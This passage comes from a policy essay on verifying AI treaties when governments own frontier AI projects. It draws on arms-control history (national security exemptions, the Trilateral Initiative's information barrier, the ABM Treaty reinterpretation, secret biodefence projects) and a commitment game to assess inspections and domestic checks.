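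These cases include only programs that someone exposed or a government chose to reveal. They leave out programs that stayed hidden and most states that kept their promises, since uneventful inspections attract little attention. The number of known violations therefore depends on both how often states cheat and how often they are caught. The table uses invented figures to show how misleading that count can be.

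| | Programs under a treaty | Programs that cheat | Share of cheats exposed | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example A:** state-run | 100 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| **Example A:** private | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| **Example B:** state-run | 100 | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| **Example B:** private | 100 | 10 | 60% | 6 |

In example A, state programs cheat as often as private ones but look three times worse in the record. In example B, they cheat three times as often but look the same in the record. Nobody can tell from a list of scandals which example is closer to the truth.

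Hidden programs also take a long time to expose. Seventeen years passed between the Soviet signature and Pasechnik's defection, and inspectors took more than 12 years to find the munitions that Syria had left out of its declaration. If those delays are typical, most violations that began in the past decade would still be secret.

Inspectors also learned most about states whose governments had collapsed, lost a war or changed course, including Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Africa and, for a few years, Russia. Nobody has opened the American or Chinese state archives in the same way, yet those two countries' promises matter most for AI. Most of what the public knows about secret American weapons research came from journalists and Congress, as with the small germ factory in Nevada. An American state project might therefore leak sooner than Biopreparat did, but the government could still keep inspectors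 out.

A useful study would cover every program subject to a treaty, including those with no scandal, and record who owned each one, whether it complied and how outsiders found out. Vaynman and Volpe's survey of 24 technologies counts which weapons states managed to limit, but does not track who kept to the limits afterwards. Even with a complete record, it would be hard to separate the effects of ownership and politics, because most of the governments that hid weapons programs were dictatorships, which would probably have hidden privately owned programs too.

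Few private weapons programs exist to compare with state ones. Governments are the main buyers of weapons of mass destruction and forbid private citizens to build them, so the private cases are mostly suppliers, such as A. Q. Khan's network, or small groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo. The inspection record of ordinary chemical companies is weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, because no arms control treaty has yet covered a private industry with as strong a commercial reason to break it as AI companies would have.

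## What national security exemptions would close to inspectors

The Soviet Union and Iraq kept inspectors away from their weapons programs by breaking promises. A government can also keep inspectors out lawfully if a treaty or its own law exempts national security work. Frontier AI that now falls under rules for companies could come under such an exemption if a government moved it into a state or defence program.

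Five existing clauses show how this could happen. They differ most in who decides that the exemption applies.

| Clause | Wording | Who decides that it applies | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model nuclear safeguards agreement, paragraph 14 | A state may "exercise its discretion" to move material into an activity that needs no safeguards | The state, after informing the IAEA | The IAEA, in the end before arbitrators |
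| US Additional Protocol, Article 1.b | Excludes "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" | The US government | Nobody outside it |
| US chemical weapons law, section 307 | The president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" | The president | Other treaty members, though they cannot force entry |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The supplier or user, at first | Regulators and EU courts |
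| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" | Each member state | Other members, by negotiation |

### Nuclear material for submarines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. A country without nuclear weapons may fuel a submarine with enriched uranium, and its navy would not want inspectors aboard. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement wrote paragraph 14 for such cases.

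Under the IAEA's model text, a state that wants to use this clause must tell the agency about the activity and make clear that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives from it. The state and the agency then agree when safeguards will stop and restart. The agency tracks the amount and composition of the country's exempt material, but it has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Either side can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. By 2023 no country had used the clause, though Australia and Brazil had begun discussing it with the agency for their planned submarines.

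A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a state move, say, 40,000 chips into military use after telling the monitors. Outsiders would not know what the chips were doing, but they could calculate the chips' maximum computing capacity. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days, and a rival could at least plan for that possibility.

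### The American exclusions

The US Additional Protocol gives outsiders much less access. As a nuclear weapon state, the United States did not have to accept any inspections. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department's analysis for the Senate, it accepted them voluntarily to show other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The same analysis claims "sole discretion" for the United States over when the national security exclusion applies. Britain and France are also nuclear weapon states, but NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, notes that their protocols contain no such exemption. Those protocols cover only activities linked to countries without nuclear weapons.

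The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) describes how officials apply the American exclusion:

- It covers sites the department owns or leases, and also military research that it pays for elsewhere.
- It can cover a neighbouring site if a visit there might give inspectors access to a defence site.
- If officials lack the information to judge a site, they exclude it until the information arrives.
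- They can withdraw a site that is already under inspection, temporarily or indefinitely.

Private contractors can also benefit from the national security exemption. Under *National security exclusion*, a defence procurement rule, a contractor that must declare an activity notifies the Pentagon manager in charge of its contract, who assesses the security risk. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain information*, bars officials from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance" or opening it to IAEA inspectors under the protocol. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, would be a plausible home for a national AGI project.

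These exclusions do little harm to the nuclear treaty, because it allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) says there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here". The same wording would do far more damage to a treaty limiting AI training, because the exempt program might be the only one in the country able to break the limit.

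The president's power to refuse chemical weapons inspections is also broad. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the president can refuse an inspection of a government site or private factory after determining that it "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exemption and does not allow members to add one when they join. A refusal could therefore be legal in the United States and still breach the treaty, just as Germany's neutrality orders did not excuse its treaty breach in the *Wimbledon* case. Other members could object and vote to restrict American rights under the treaty, but the inspectors would still lack access.

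The Chemical Weapons Convention could not have worked with a general defence exemption, because armed forces were the main owners of chemical weapons. Its inspectors therefore visit defence sites such as Porton Down. An agreement to limit military AI or a state AGI project would need to cover defence sites for the same reason.

### How AI could leave the rules that cover companies

The European Commission can test general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, and can demand documents from the companies that offer them and fine those companies. A merged American project that worked only for the armed forces would not offer its models there, so the Commission would lose these powers over it. Article 2(3) of the AI Act would also exclude any system that European armed forces used only for defence. American states would also lose their influence, because they generally cannot regulate federal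 operations without permission from Congress.

The EU exemption depends on what a system is for and applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that works only for a defence ministry gets the same treatment as the ministry. But it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a national project sold the same system to European hospitals, the EU's ordinary rules would apply to it. Governments also cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, as the EU's highest court held in several surveillance cases.

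The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The convention excludes defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. No court rules on disputes between parties. The convention has no inspectors, so the exclusions make little practical difference to other countries. They still set a discouraging precedent, because the first binding international treaty on AI leaves out the uses that would matter most in an agreement between the United States and China.

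If a country's only frontier developer were a defence program, one national security exemption could close all of its most advanced AI to inspectors. Officials could also exempt defence work at private companies, such as the work under the contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. If they exempted only that work, inspectors could still see the rest of what the companies did.

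### Managed access in practice

A host can protect a site's secrets without exempting the whole site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists steps a host can take before a challenge inspection. Besides using the covers and restricted sample analysis that chemical companies already use, a host can remove sensitive papers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The Pentagon's instruction likewise requires officials to try managed access before they use the exclusion.

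Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads without seeing their design. Inspectors picked a missile, and the host covered its warheads before the count. If the host said an object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

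Some of these methods would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. The chemical treaty's list includes logging off computer systems, which is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve agents, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to check the computers. They would need an instrument that examined secret information and reported only the answer to an agreed question. The part of such an instrument that keeps the data in is called an *information barrier*, and nuclear scientists have built one.

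### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than their weapons programs needed. Russia proposed that IAEA inspectors monitor some of it to show other countries that the plutonium would never go back into weapons. In 1996, the two governments and the agency began a joint study called the Trilateral Initiative. The United States had already put 12 tonnes of excess material under the agency's monitoring, but could withdraw it at any time.

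Much of the remaining plutonium was still in weapon parts, whose shape, mass and composition were classified. Ordinary IAEA measurements would have revealed these details, which could have helped other countries build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapon states from giving such help. The inspectors therefore had to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning much else about it.

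*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the working group considered. The first would accept only unclassified material, which was easy but left out the weapon parts. The second would accept classified material without trying to prove it came from a warhead. The third would confirm that an item was a particular warhead or component, and the fourth would follow weapons from the moment they came off a missile. The group chose the second level because it was difficult but looked achievable. Inspectors would know that they were monitoring weapons-grade plutonium but not whether it came from a dismantled weapon.

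The group first looked for a measurement that could not pick up secrets at all, and found none. It then agreed to let sensitive detectors take full measurements inside a closed system, and to show inspectors only whether each item passed three tests:

1. The container holds plutonium.
2. The plutonium is weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
3. There is more of it than an agreed minimum.

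The first two tests used gamma rays, whose energies identify each form of plutonium and show the proportions. For the third, the system combined those proportions with a count of neutrons, which plutonium-240 regularly emits in small bursts. Suppose the neutron count indicated 0.15 kilograms of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays indicated 6 grams of it for every 100 grams of plutonium-239. The container would then hold about 2.5 kilograms of plutonium-239 and 2.65 kilograms of plutonium in all. If the minimum were 2 kilograms, the inspector would see a green light but none of these figures.

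Under the plan, the sealed containers would then go to a plant that turned the plutonium into reactor fuel. Inspectors would monitor everything that entered or left the plant and could go inside once a year under managed access to check that no weapon parts were piling up. The draft legal agreement would have kept the material under monitoring indefinitely, with a few exceptions, such as dilution that made it useless. The first sites would have been a Russian store at Mayak and an American one at Savannah River, in South Carolina.

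### What worked, and why nobody used it

American scientists demonstrated a similar measuring system to a Russian delegation, which chose a plutonium sample for a repeat measurement. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the hosts also tested whether the system would protect its owner's secrets, and showed that it shut down if anyone tried to breach the information barrier.

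It was harder to make both sides trust the same machine. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) describes two demands that seem to contradict each other: the system must release no secrets, and inspectors must still be confident that its answer is true. A host could rig a machine to show green every time. If the IAEA supplied the machine instead, American or Russian security officials would want to take it apart first, using methods they would not disclose. The agency would then have to make sure that nobody had altered it.

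The working group's solution was for all three parties to design, build, test and check the equipment together. Scientists from both countries continued the work after the initiative ended, and a Russian weapons institute in Sarov built a prototype called AVNG. It has an open mode, which displays all the data from unclassified plutonium so that inspectors can see whether the detectors work, and a secure mode, which displays only red and green lights. *Testing the AVNG* gives its mass threshold as 2 kilograms. The institute demonstrated the prototype to an American and Russian audience in June 2009, using several kilograms of real plutonium.

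By then the initiative had been over for seven years. According to Shea, a treaty was close in November 2001, but the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament program that included it, and President Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate plutonium disposal deal had also taken much of the political attention. In September 2002 the two governments declared the study a success and closed it, and no inspector ever used the system on material either country had submitted.

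Shea thinks the two countries could have negotiated working agreements within a few months. In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent monitoring. Mayhew (2021) is more cautious in *Verification Is Possible*, noting that the parties had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment, who would pay for the monitoring, or when material counted as permanently out of weapons use. They had also developed the method only for plutonium, not highly enriched uranium. Mayhew still thinks they could probably have resolved the first three problems with more time, and blames the loss of political will.

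The initiative is good evidence that two rivals can build an instrument that checks a secret object without revealing it, but much weaker evidence that they will use one. The two governments were on good terms, and the material was surplus, so neither had to give up anything it still wanted. A request to inspect a rival's working military AI program would demand far more.

### Inside a military AI data centre

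Suppose China wanted to check that an American military data centre with 40,000 chips was not training a model above an agreed limit. Chinese inspectors would need answers to four questions, but they would not need to know what the models were for.

| What the rival must know | What the owner could not show | What an instrument or inspector could report |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Other equipment in the rooms | A count of chips, with everything else under covers |
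| How much computing have they done? | Hourly activity, which might reveal preparations for an operation | One total for an agreed period |
| Did they run only the declared jobs? | Model weights, code and intelligence data | Pass or fail, after a re-run of random samples |
| Did they share a job with another site? | The contents of messages | Whether outside traffic stayed below an agreed speed |

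Keeping military computing secret conflicts with detecting violations quickly. A monthly total of computing use would reveal little about what the armed forces were doing on any given day, and it would arrive soon enough to catch a 72-day run of 10^26 operations. But the same chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, in about 17 hours. A monthly report would come too late to catch that run, and China might learn from hourly reports when the Pentagon was busy.

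Re-running samples of the declared work would be the closest equivalent to the plutonium test, because inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. The host would probably insist on keeping these clusters on its own site, because training data from intelligence agencies could not leave.

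Both sides would have to trust a cluster like this, which raises the authentication problem again. The trilateral scientists had to authenticate one measuring system built from detectors they understood well, whereas inspectors at a data centre might need to authenticate thousands of far more complicated devices. Baker and colleagues list a method for scanning a finished chip and checking that it matches its published design as one of the research tasks.

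Another method uses *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart suggest using them to test a model's abilities confidentially and to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But a military owner would control the building, the power supply and the staff, so it would have ample opportunity to attack chips whose security is already doubtful.

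The AVNG tested for a minimum amount of plutonium, so a country that hid plutonium from the detectors would fail, whereas under a cap on training the owner passes by hiding computation. Even a reliable instrument therefore proves little unless the inspectors know that it is connected to every chip. They would still have to look into every room that could hold chips, which is where the military owner would most want to use covers.

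Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if inspectors can ask many questions. If they could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers could place the size of the owner's largest run in one of 1,024 ranges. The trilateral group avoided this by fixing the questions and thresholds beforehand. An AI treaty would need to do the same and limit how often inspectors could ask.

### A narrower exemption

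A treaty could exempt some military work without exempting a whole program. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state keep up to one kilogram of plutonium outside safeguards on request. That is about an eighth of what the agency assumes is enough for a bomb, so the exemption helps laboratories but is too small to supply a weapon.

An AI treaty could set the number of exempt chips in the same way. At the same speed per chip, about 7,900 chips would perform 10^26 operations in a year. If the treaty capped training at that level, it could exempt 1,000 chips, about an eighth of that number, and the armed forces could use them without explaining what they were for. With a cap of 10^24, about 79 chips would be enough for a forbidden run, so the same rule would exempt only about ten, leaving almost no room for secret military computing.

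For anything larger, the treaty could require notice and a running count, as paragraph 14 does for submarine fuel, and let arbitrators hear disputes. Baker and colleagues also point out that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that a rival would not have to prove what inspectors had been kept from seeing. The United States would find this hard to accept because its nuclear protocol leaves decisions to refuse access entirely to its own officials. China would object for the same reason to inspections of its military data centres.

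An exemption of 1,000 chips might be enough for a small military laboratory, but a national AGI project would use hundreds of times as many. If a government ran the project through its defence ministry, it would have to let inspectors into the project or leave its rival unable to check the country's most advanced AI.

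## When the government is both developer and judge of compliance

Even after inspectors gain access to a national project, the two governments may disagree about whether the treaty allows the project's work. Each government first decides that question for itself. If the government owns the project, a regulator who finds a breach is accusing fellow officials, and perhaps the president who appointed the regulator.

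Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations. A national project uses 0.8 × 10^26 to pre-train a model and another 0.7 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The project exceeded the limit by half if the two stages count as one run, but complied if they count as two. Better monitoring would not settle the question, because nobody disputes how many operations the project performed. The first person to decide what counts as a run would be a government lawyer whose colleagues wanted the model.

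### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power had a similar conflict. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging and regulating commercial nuclear power. Congress later abolished the commission through a law that President Gerald Ford signed in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. A separate research agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, took over most of the rest.

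According to the NRC's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters had good reason to agree, because few people trust approval from an agency whose job is to promote the technology, even when the approval is correct.

The Atomic Energy Commission regulated plants owned mostly by private companies. Its conflict of interest came from its duty to promote them, so a government can have this problem without owning what it regulates. An administration that describes AI companies as a national shield, or holds shares in them, would not be a neutral regulator either, but it would at least be judging the companies' conduct rather than its own.

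Congress did not apply the same remedy to nuclear weapons work. The Energy Department still sets and enforces most of the safety rules at its own weapons laboratories. In 1988 Congress added an outside adviser, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them. A national AGI project that served the armed forces would probably end up with a similar arrangement unless Congress insisted on something stronger.

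### How Washington reviews its own compliance

The United States also judges its own compliance with arms control treaties. Defense Department managers must get a review before going ahead with a program that might conflict with a treaty. Department lawyers and policy staff sit on standing review groups for particular treaties, and difficult cases go to more senior officials.

The State Department reports to Congress each year on compliance, with one part on the United States and a longer one on other countries. Its findings about the United States are routinely favourable and depend heavily on what American agencies report about themselves. Its findings about other countries draw on American intelligence, and the accused governments usually reject them. A Chinese reader would see a government that clears itself and accuses its rivals, though that pattern doesn't show whether the findings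 are accurate.

### Three secret biodefence projects

The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on germs for protective purposes, but it does not define defensive research. A government that creates something dangerous in order to study it therefore has to judge its own intentions.

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described three American projects that raised this problem. In one, called Clear Vision, the CIA tried to buy a miniature Soviet germ bomb, failed, and built a model without a fuse. It tested the model at Battelle, a military contractor, to see how well it spread its contents. In another, the Pentagon assembled the small germ factory in Nevada and ran it with harmless substitutes. The third was still a plan. After Moscow failed to provide a sample of an unusual anthrax strain that Russian scientists had engineered, the Pentagon's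 intelligence arm wanted to recreate the strain to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The CIA's lawyers approved Clear Vision because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had begun, and a White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also approved it. When the tests ended in 2000, officials reopened the question of whether the project was legal and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA disagreed, but it ended the project before President Clinton left office.

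Pentagon lawyers approved the anthrax plan. Former Clinton officials told the reporters that the Pentagon had not informed the White House about the factory and that nobody had briefed Clinton on any of the projects.

The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, gave a different account on the day the story appeared, saying that all the work had gone through legal reviews, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress (Brugger, 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the convention, considered the research "foolish, but not illegal" and thought the government should have done it openly.

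The government may well have been right about the law. But the people who decided worked for the agencies that wanted the projects or for the president, and the treaty's other members did not know the question had come up. The inspection protocol would probably have opened Battelle's laboratory in Ohio to inspectors, and some administration officials said that keeping the projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting it that summer, though Clarke denied this.

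The rejection and the disclosures did little immediate harm to American diplomacy. European governments said nothing in public, and the 11 September attacks came a week after the story. Leonard thought marginal violations rarely become big issues unless a government has another reason to raise them. But a European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country of doing such work, and that other countries could now more easily describe their own work as biodefence.

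A national AGI project could easily face the same problem. Its managers might want to train a model that attacks computer networks to test defences against such models. If the treaty allowed defensive research, the government would again be judging whether its own intentions were defensive, and its rival would have to judge them from outside.

### The 1985 reinterpretation

A government can also change its reading of a treaty years after signing it. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defences, some of them space-based, against nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred both superpowers from developing, testing or deploying space-based defences. In October 1985 Reagan's administration announced that the treaty allowed development and testing, but not deployment, of such defences if they used new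 technology.

The argument was about how to read two passages. The treaty defines an anti-missile system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. An attached agreed statement deals with systems that might later use "other physical principles", such as lasers. On the new, permissive reading, the definition covered only the equipment of 1972, so lasers were covered by the agreed statement, which restricted their deployment but not their development. On the traditional, restrictive reading, "currently" only described what existed in 1972, and the ban applied to future systems too.

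Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found the wording ambiguous but thought that an unbiased reader would probably prefer the restrictive reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly do so if it covered only the technology of its day. John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the American negotiators, argued that the Soviet Union would not have agreed to limit only existing technology, in which it was strong, when the United States was strong in exotic technology.

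The permissive side also had some evidence. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, wrote that in the original talks the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union had resisted them.

The origin of the new reading was at least as worrying for a treaty partner as its content. It came from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who supported SDI. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told Reagan that it had come to light while officials were studying the treaty to find the boundaries of the SDI program (McFarlane, 1985, *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group*). McFarlane announced it on television on 6 October, two days after a closed meeting of officials had adopted it. The administration apparently did not first raise it in the joint commission that the treaty had created to discuss questions of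 interpretation. The chief of the Soviet general staff called the new reading "deliberate deceit".

A day after the broadcast, Nitze pointed out in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that if the United States isolated single sentences to make room for SDI, it would weaken its own case that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty. That case relied on reading the treaty as a whole, while the Soviet defence relied on reading one agreed statement in isolation.

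Reagan chose a compromise on 11 October. The White House directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) called the permissive reading of the treaty "fully justified" but kept SDI within the restrictive one. It also demanded that the Soviet Union correct its behaviour over the radar. When a reporter asked whether the Soviets could now also develop and test exotic weapons, Perle agreed that they could.

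Perle's answer shows that a state that interprets its own promises is restrained mainly by its rival's ability to use the same interpretation. If American lawyers decided that reinforcement learning did not count towards a cap on training, Chinese lawyers could decide the same. This restraint is weaker when one side is well ahead in the technology, as the United States was in 1985, because the leader gains more from a loose reading than its rival does.

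The restrictive reading did constrain the program. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained in early 1987 that engineers had redesigned Delta 181, originally an interception test, so that it would miss. He wanted to switch to the permissive reading quickly, and his colleagues worried about how Congress would react.

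The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had told Congress that the Senate's 1972 hearings supported the permissive reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *The Treaty Power* (Biden and Ritch, 1989) reports that when senators checked, he retreated and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. This account is partisan, since Joseph Biden, then a senator, was one of Sofaer's main opponents and John Ritch worked for the Senate's foreign relations committee. But Sofaer himself conceded flaws in his review of the hearings.

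Senators also wanted the classified negotiating record, and Frye (1986) complained in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* that getting it from the executive branch had taken many months. Sam Nunn, chair of the Armed Services Committee, then found "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the Senate had understood the treaty to ban this work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Sofaer responded with a 300-page study that again defended the permissive reading. Congress still blocked the disputed tests through an amendment to the 1987 defence bill.

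When the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, it added the Biden Condition, which requires the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. The president cannot adopt a different interpretation without the Senate's approval or a new law. In 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the restrictive reading of the ABM Treaty (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

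Congress could do all this because Reagan had announced SDI on television and the opposition controlled the Senate from 1987. It could do far less about the biodefence projects, which few members can have known about. It would also have less evidence if Trump and Xi limited AI through an executive agreement, because there would be no Senate hearings to show what the president had promised.

### Private firms that grade themselves

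Private AI companies have a similar conflict of interest. Each writes its own safety rules, tests its own models against them and decides what to publish. Hastings-Woodhouse found that the companies' danger thresholds were often vague, and that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask company staff under oath whether any safety tests produced results too embarrassing to publish.

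In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can follow a model through training, whereas an ordinary auditor might see only the finished model and some documents. Both pledges are voluntary, as is the White House Accord's promise of outside audits.

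How useful an embedded evaluator is to a foreign government depends on the contract. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can stop them from publishing, Chinese officials would learn little. If the evaluators have to report any run above a treaty limit to the American regulator, and the regulator has to pass the report on, the evaluators could help with verification.

Nationalisation could easily end these arrangements, because the companies made the pledges. The project would have to make its own, and its evaluators would probably need security clearances from the government they were evaluating.

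### Who could check a state project

The table compares ways of checking a national project and how much each would reassure a rival.

| Check | What it could do | Who would learn the result | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with statutory power | Refuse to approve a training run | Project leaders, and the public if the board published its votes | Moderate if the president could not overrule it |
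| Congressional committees | Question officials and cut off money | Committee members, or everyone if Congress passed a law | Low for secret briefings, higher for published laws |
| Protected whistleblowing | Expose a breach that managers had hidden | Officials inside the government, as a rule | Low unless reports went further |
| Foreign or international inspectors | Check the facts on site | The treaty partner | High on facts, low on disputed wording |
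| Arbitrators | Decide what the treaty covers | Both governments | High if the decision was binding |

Hastings-Woodhouse would have her proposed expert board judge compliance. The project would need the board's approval before training a large model at a new level of compute or using a new model for certain kinds of research. Consequential decisions that the project might be unable to reverse would require more than a simple majority of the board. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors. She models their appointment on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate approval and can include at most three from one party. But she wants the board's decisions to bind the project, as the NRC's decisions bind power companies.

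Her board would need two changes before it could do much for a treaty. First, Congress would have to make treaty compliance part of the board's job, because she limits it as far as possible to technical safety, and a safe training run could still exceed an agreed cap. Second, its members would need protection from dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and board members who expected the same treatment might approve whatever the White House wanted.

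Congressional committees have more independence than any board the president appoints, and since the midterms they have had more reason to use it. The amendment that stopped the SDI tests was part of a published law, so Soviet officials could see that Reagan had lost the money for the tests.

Whistleblower rules mostly help a government find out what its own staff know. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying an NRC procedure in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Someone else can present the case to keep the employee anonymous. She notes that the legal protection for people who use such channels is untested, and that the rules for contractors protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which can be hard to prove with AI. A treaty breach might not be dangerous, so a law would have to protect reports of breaches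 separately.

Even a well-protected report may never leave the government. The State Department official who objected to Clear Vision could argue with the CIA, but Russia learned of the project from a newspaper. William Sims, a State Department lawyer who resigned over the reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty, testified about it publicly to the Senate. He could discuss the treaty openly because it was published, but an official could not do the same with a classified training run.

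Chinese officials might take some reassurance from American domestic checks, but American officials would take very little from similar bodies in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. Of the checks in the table, only foreign or international inspectors could establish the facts in both countries without relying on either government's word.

Inspectors would have helped in 2001, because the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not know the biodefence projects existed, but they could not have settled the arguments about what that convention and the ABM Treaty meant. Reagan briefly considered outside monitoring for SDI. At the 1987 meeting he suggested sharing a worldwide missile defence and letting an international group monitor the American work. Nitze objected that the Soviets would fill the group with people they could influence. When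 Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead, Reagan said it would not.

Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, suggested that the United States should consider international adjudication for disputes over what a treaty means, though he found it difficult to imagine for an arms treaty with the Soviets. It is no easier to imagine Washington or Beijing letting foreign judges rule on its most important AI program. Negotiators could reduce the need for judges by settling likely disputes in the treaty text. For example, a clause that added up the computation used in every stage of training a model would decide whether the project that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations in one stage and 0.7 × 10^26 in another had broken the limit. Lawyers would probably still argue about when an updated model counts as a new one.

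## Whether a state's promises about its own program last

Two governments can agree on exactly what a treaty means, and one of them can still decide a few years later to stop obeying it. When a state runs its own AGI project, its promise to limit the project is a promise about its own future conduct. A rival has three things to judge:

- **Ability.** Can the government do what it promises?
- **Will.** Will this government, or the next one, still want to keep the promise later?
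- **Warning.** If the government changes its mind, will the rival notice early enough to respond?

The case for a national project is mostly about a government's ability to keep its promises. A president who controls all frontier training can order it to stop, but can also order it to restart. Most of the arms agreements that have collapsed since 2000 did so because governments chose not to keep them, though they could have.

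### Why a promise needs a cost

In the 1950s, when the United States was trying to convince others that it would fight for distant allies, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state makes its promises credible by tying its own hands, so that backing out becomes very damaging or impossible (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

Martin (2010) uses a two-step game in *International Institutions* to show why the cost matters. This version uses an AI pause and invented numbers. In the first period, state A promises to pause its project and state B decides whether to pause too. In the second, A either keeps its promise or resumes training. If B never pauses, both score 0. If both pause throughout, B gains 6 points, while A gains 8 if it values restraint highly (a *reliable* state) and 3 if it does not (an *unreliable* one). If A resumes while B is still paused, A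 gains 10 and B loses 4.

When A loses nothing by resuming, even a reliable A resumes, because it gets 10 points instead of 8. B can predict this, so it never pauses, and both get nothing. The reliable state would have gotten 8 points if it had been able to bind itself.

Now suppose that breaking the promise costs A 5 points in lost trade and damaged reputation, so that resuming is worth only 5. A reliable state keeps its promise and an unreliable one still breaks it. Martin calls this a weak commitment, and thinks most international institutions offer no more than that. B should pause if the probability that A is reliable is higher than

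loss if betrayed ÷ (gain from a mutual pause + loss if betrayed) = 4 ÷ (6 + 4) = 40%.

The promise itself doesn't help B estimate that probability, since both kinds of state would make it. B learns something only if A has to give something up to make the promise. If A has to give up 6 points, a reliable state still gains 2 overall, but an unreliable one that planned to cheat would lose 1, so it stays out.

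| Cost of breaking the promise | Cost of making it | Reliable state | Unreliable state | Should B pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Resumes | Resumes | No |
| 5 | 0 | Keeps it | Resumes | Only if A is more than 40% likely to be reliable |
| 8 | 0 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Yes |
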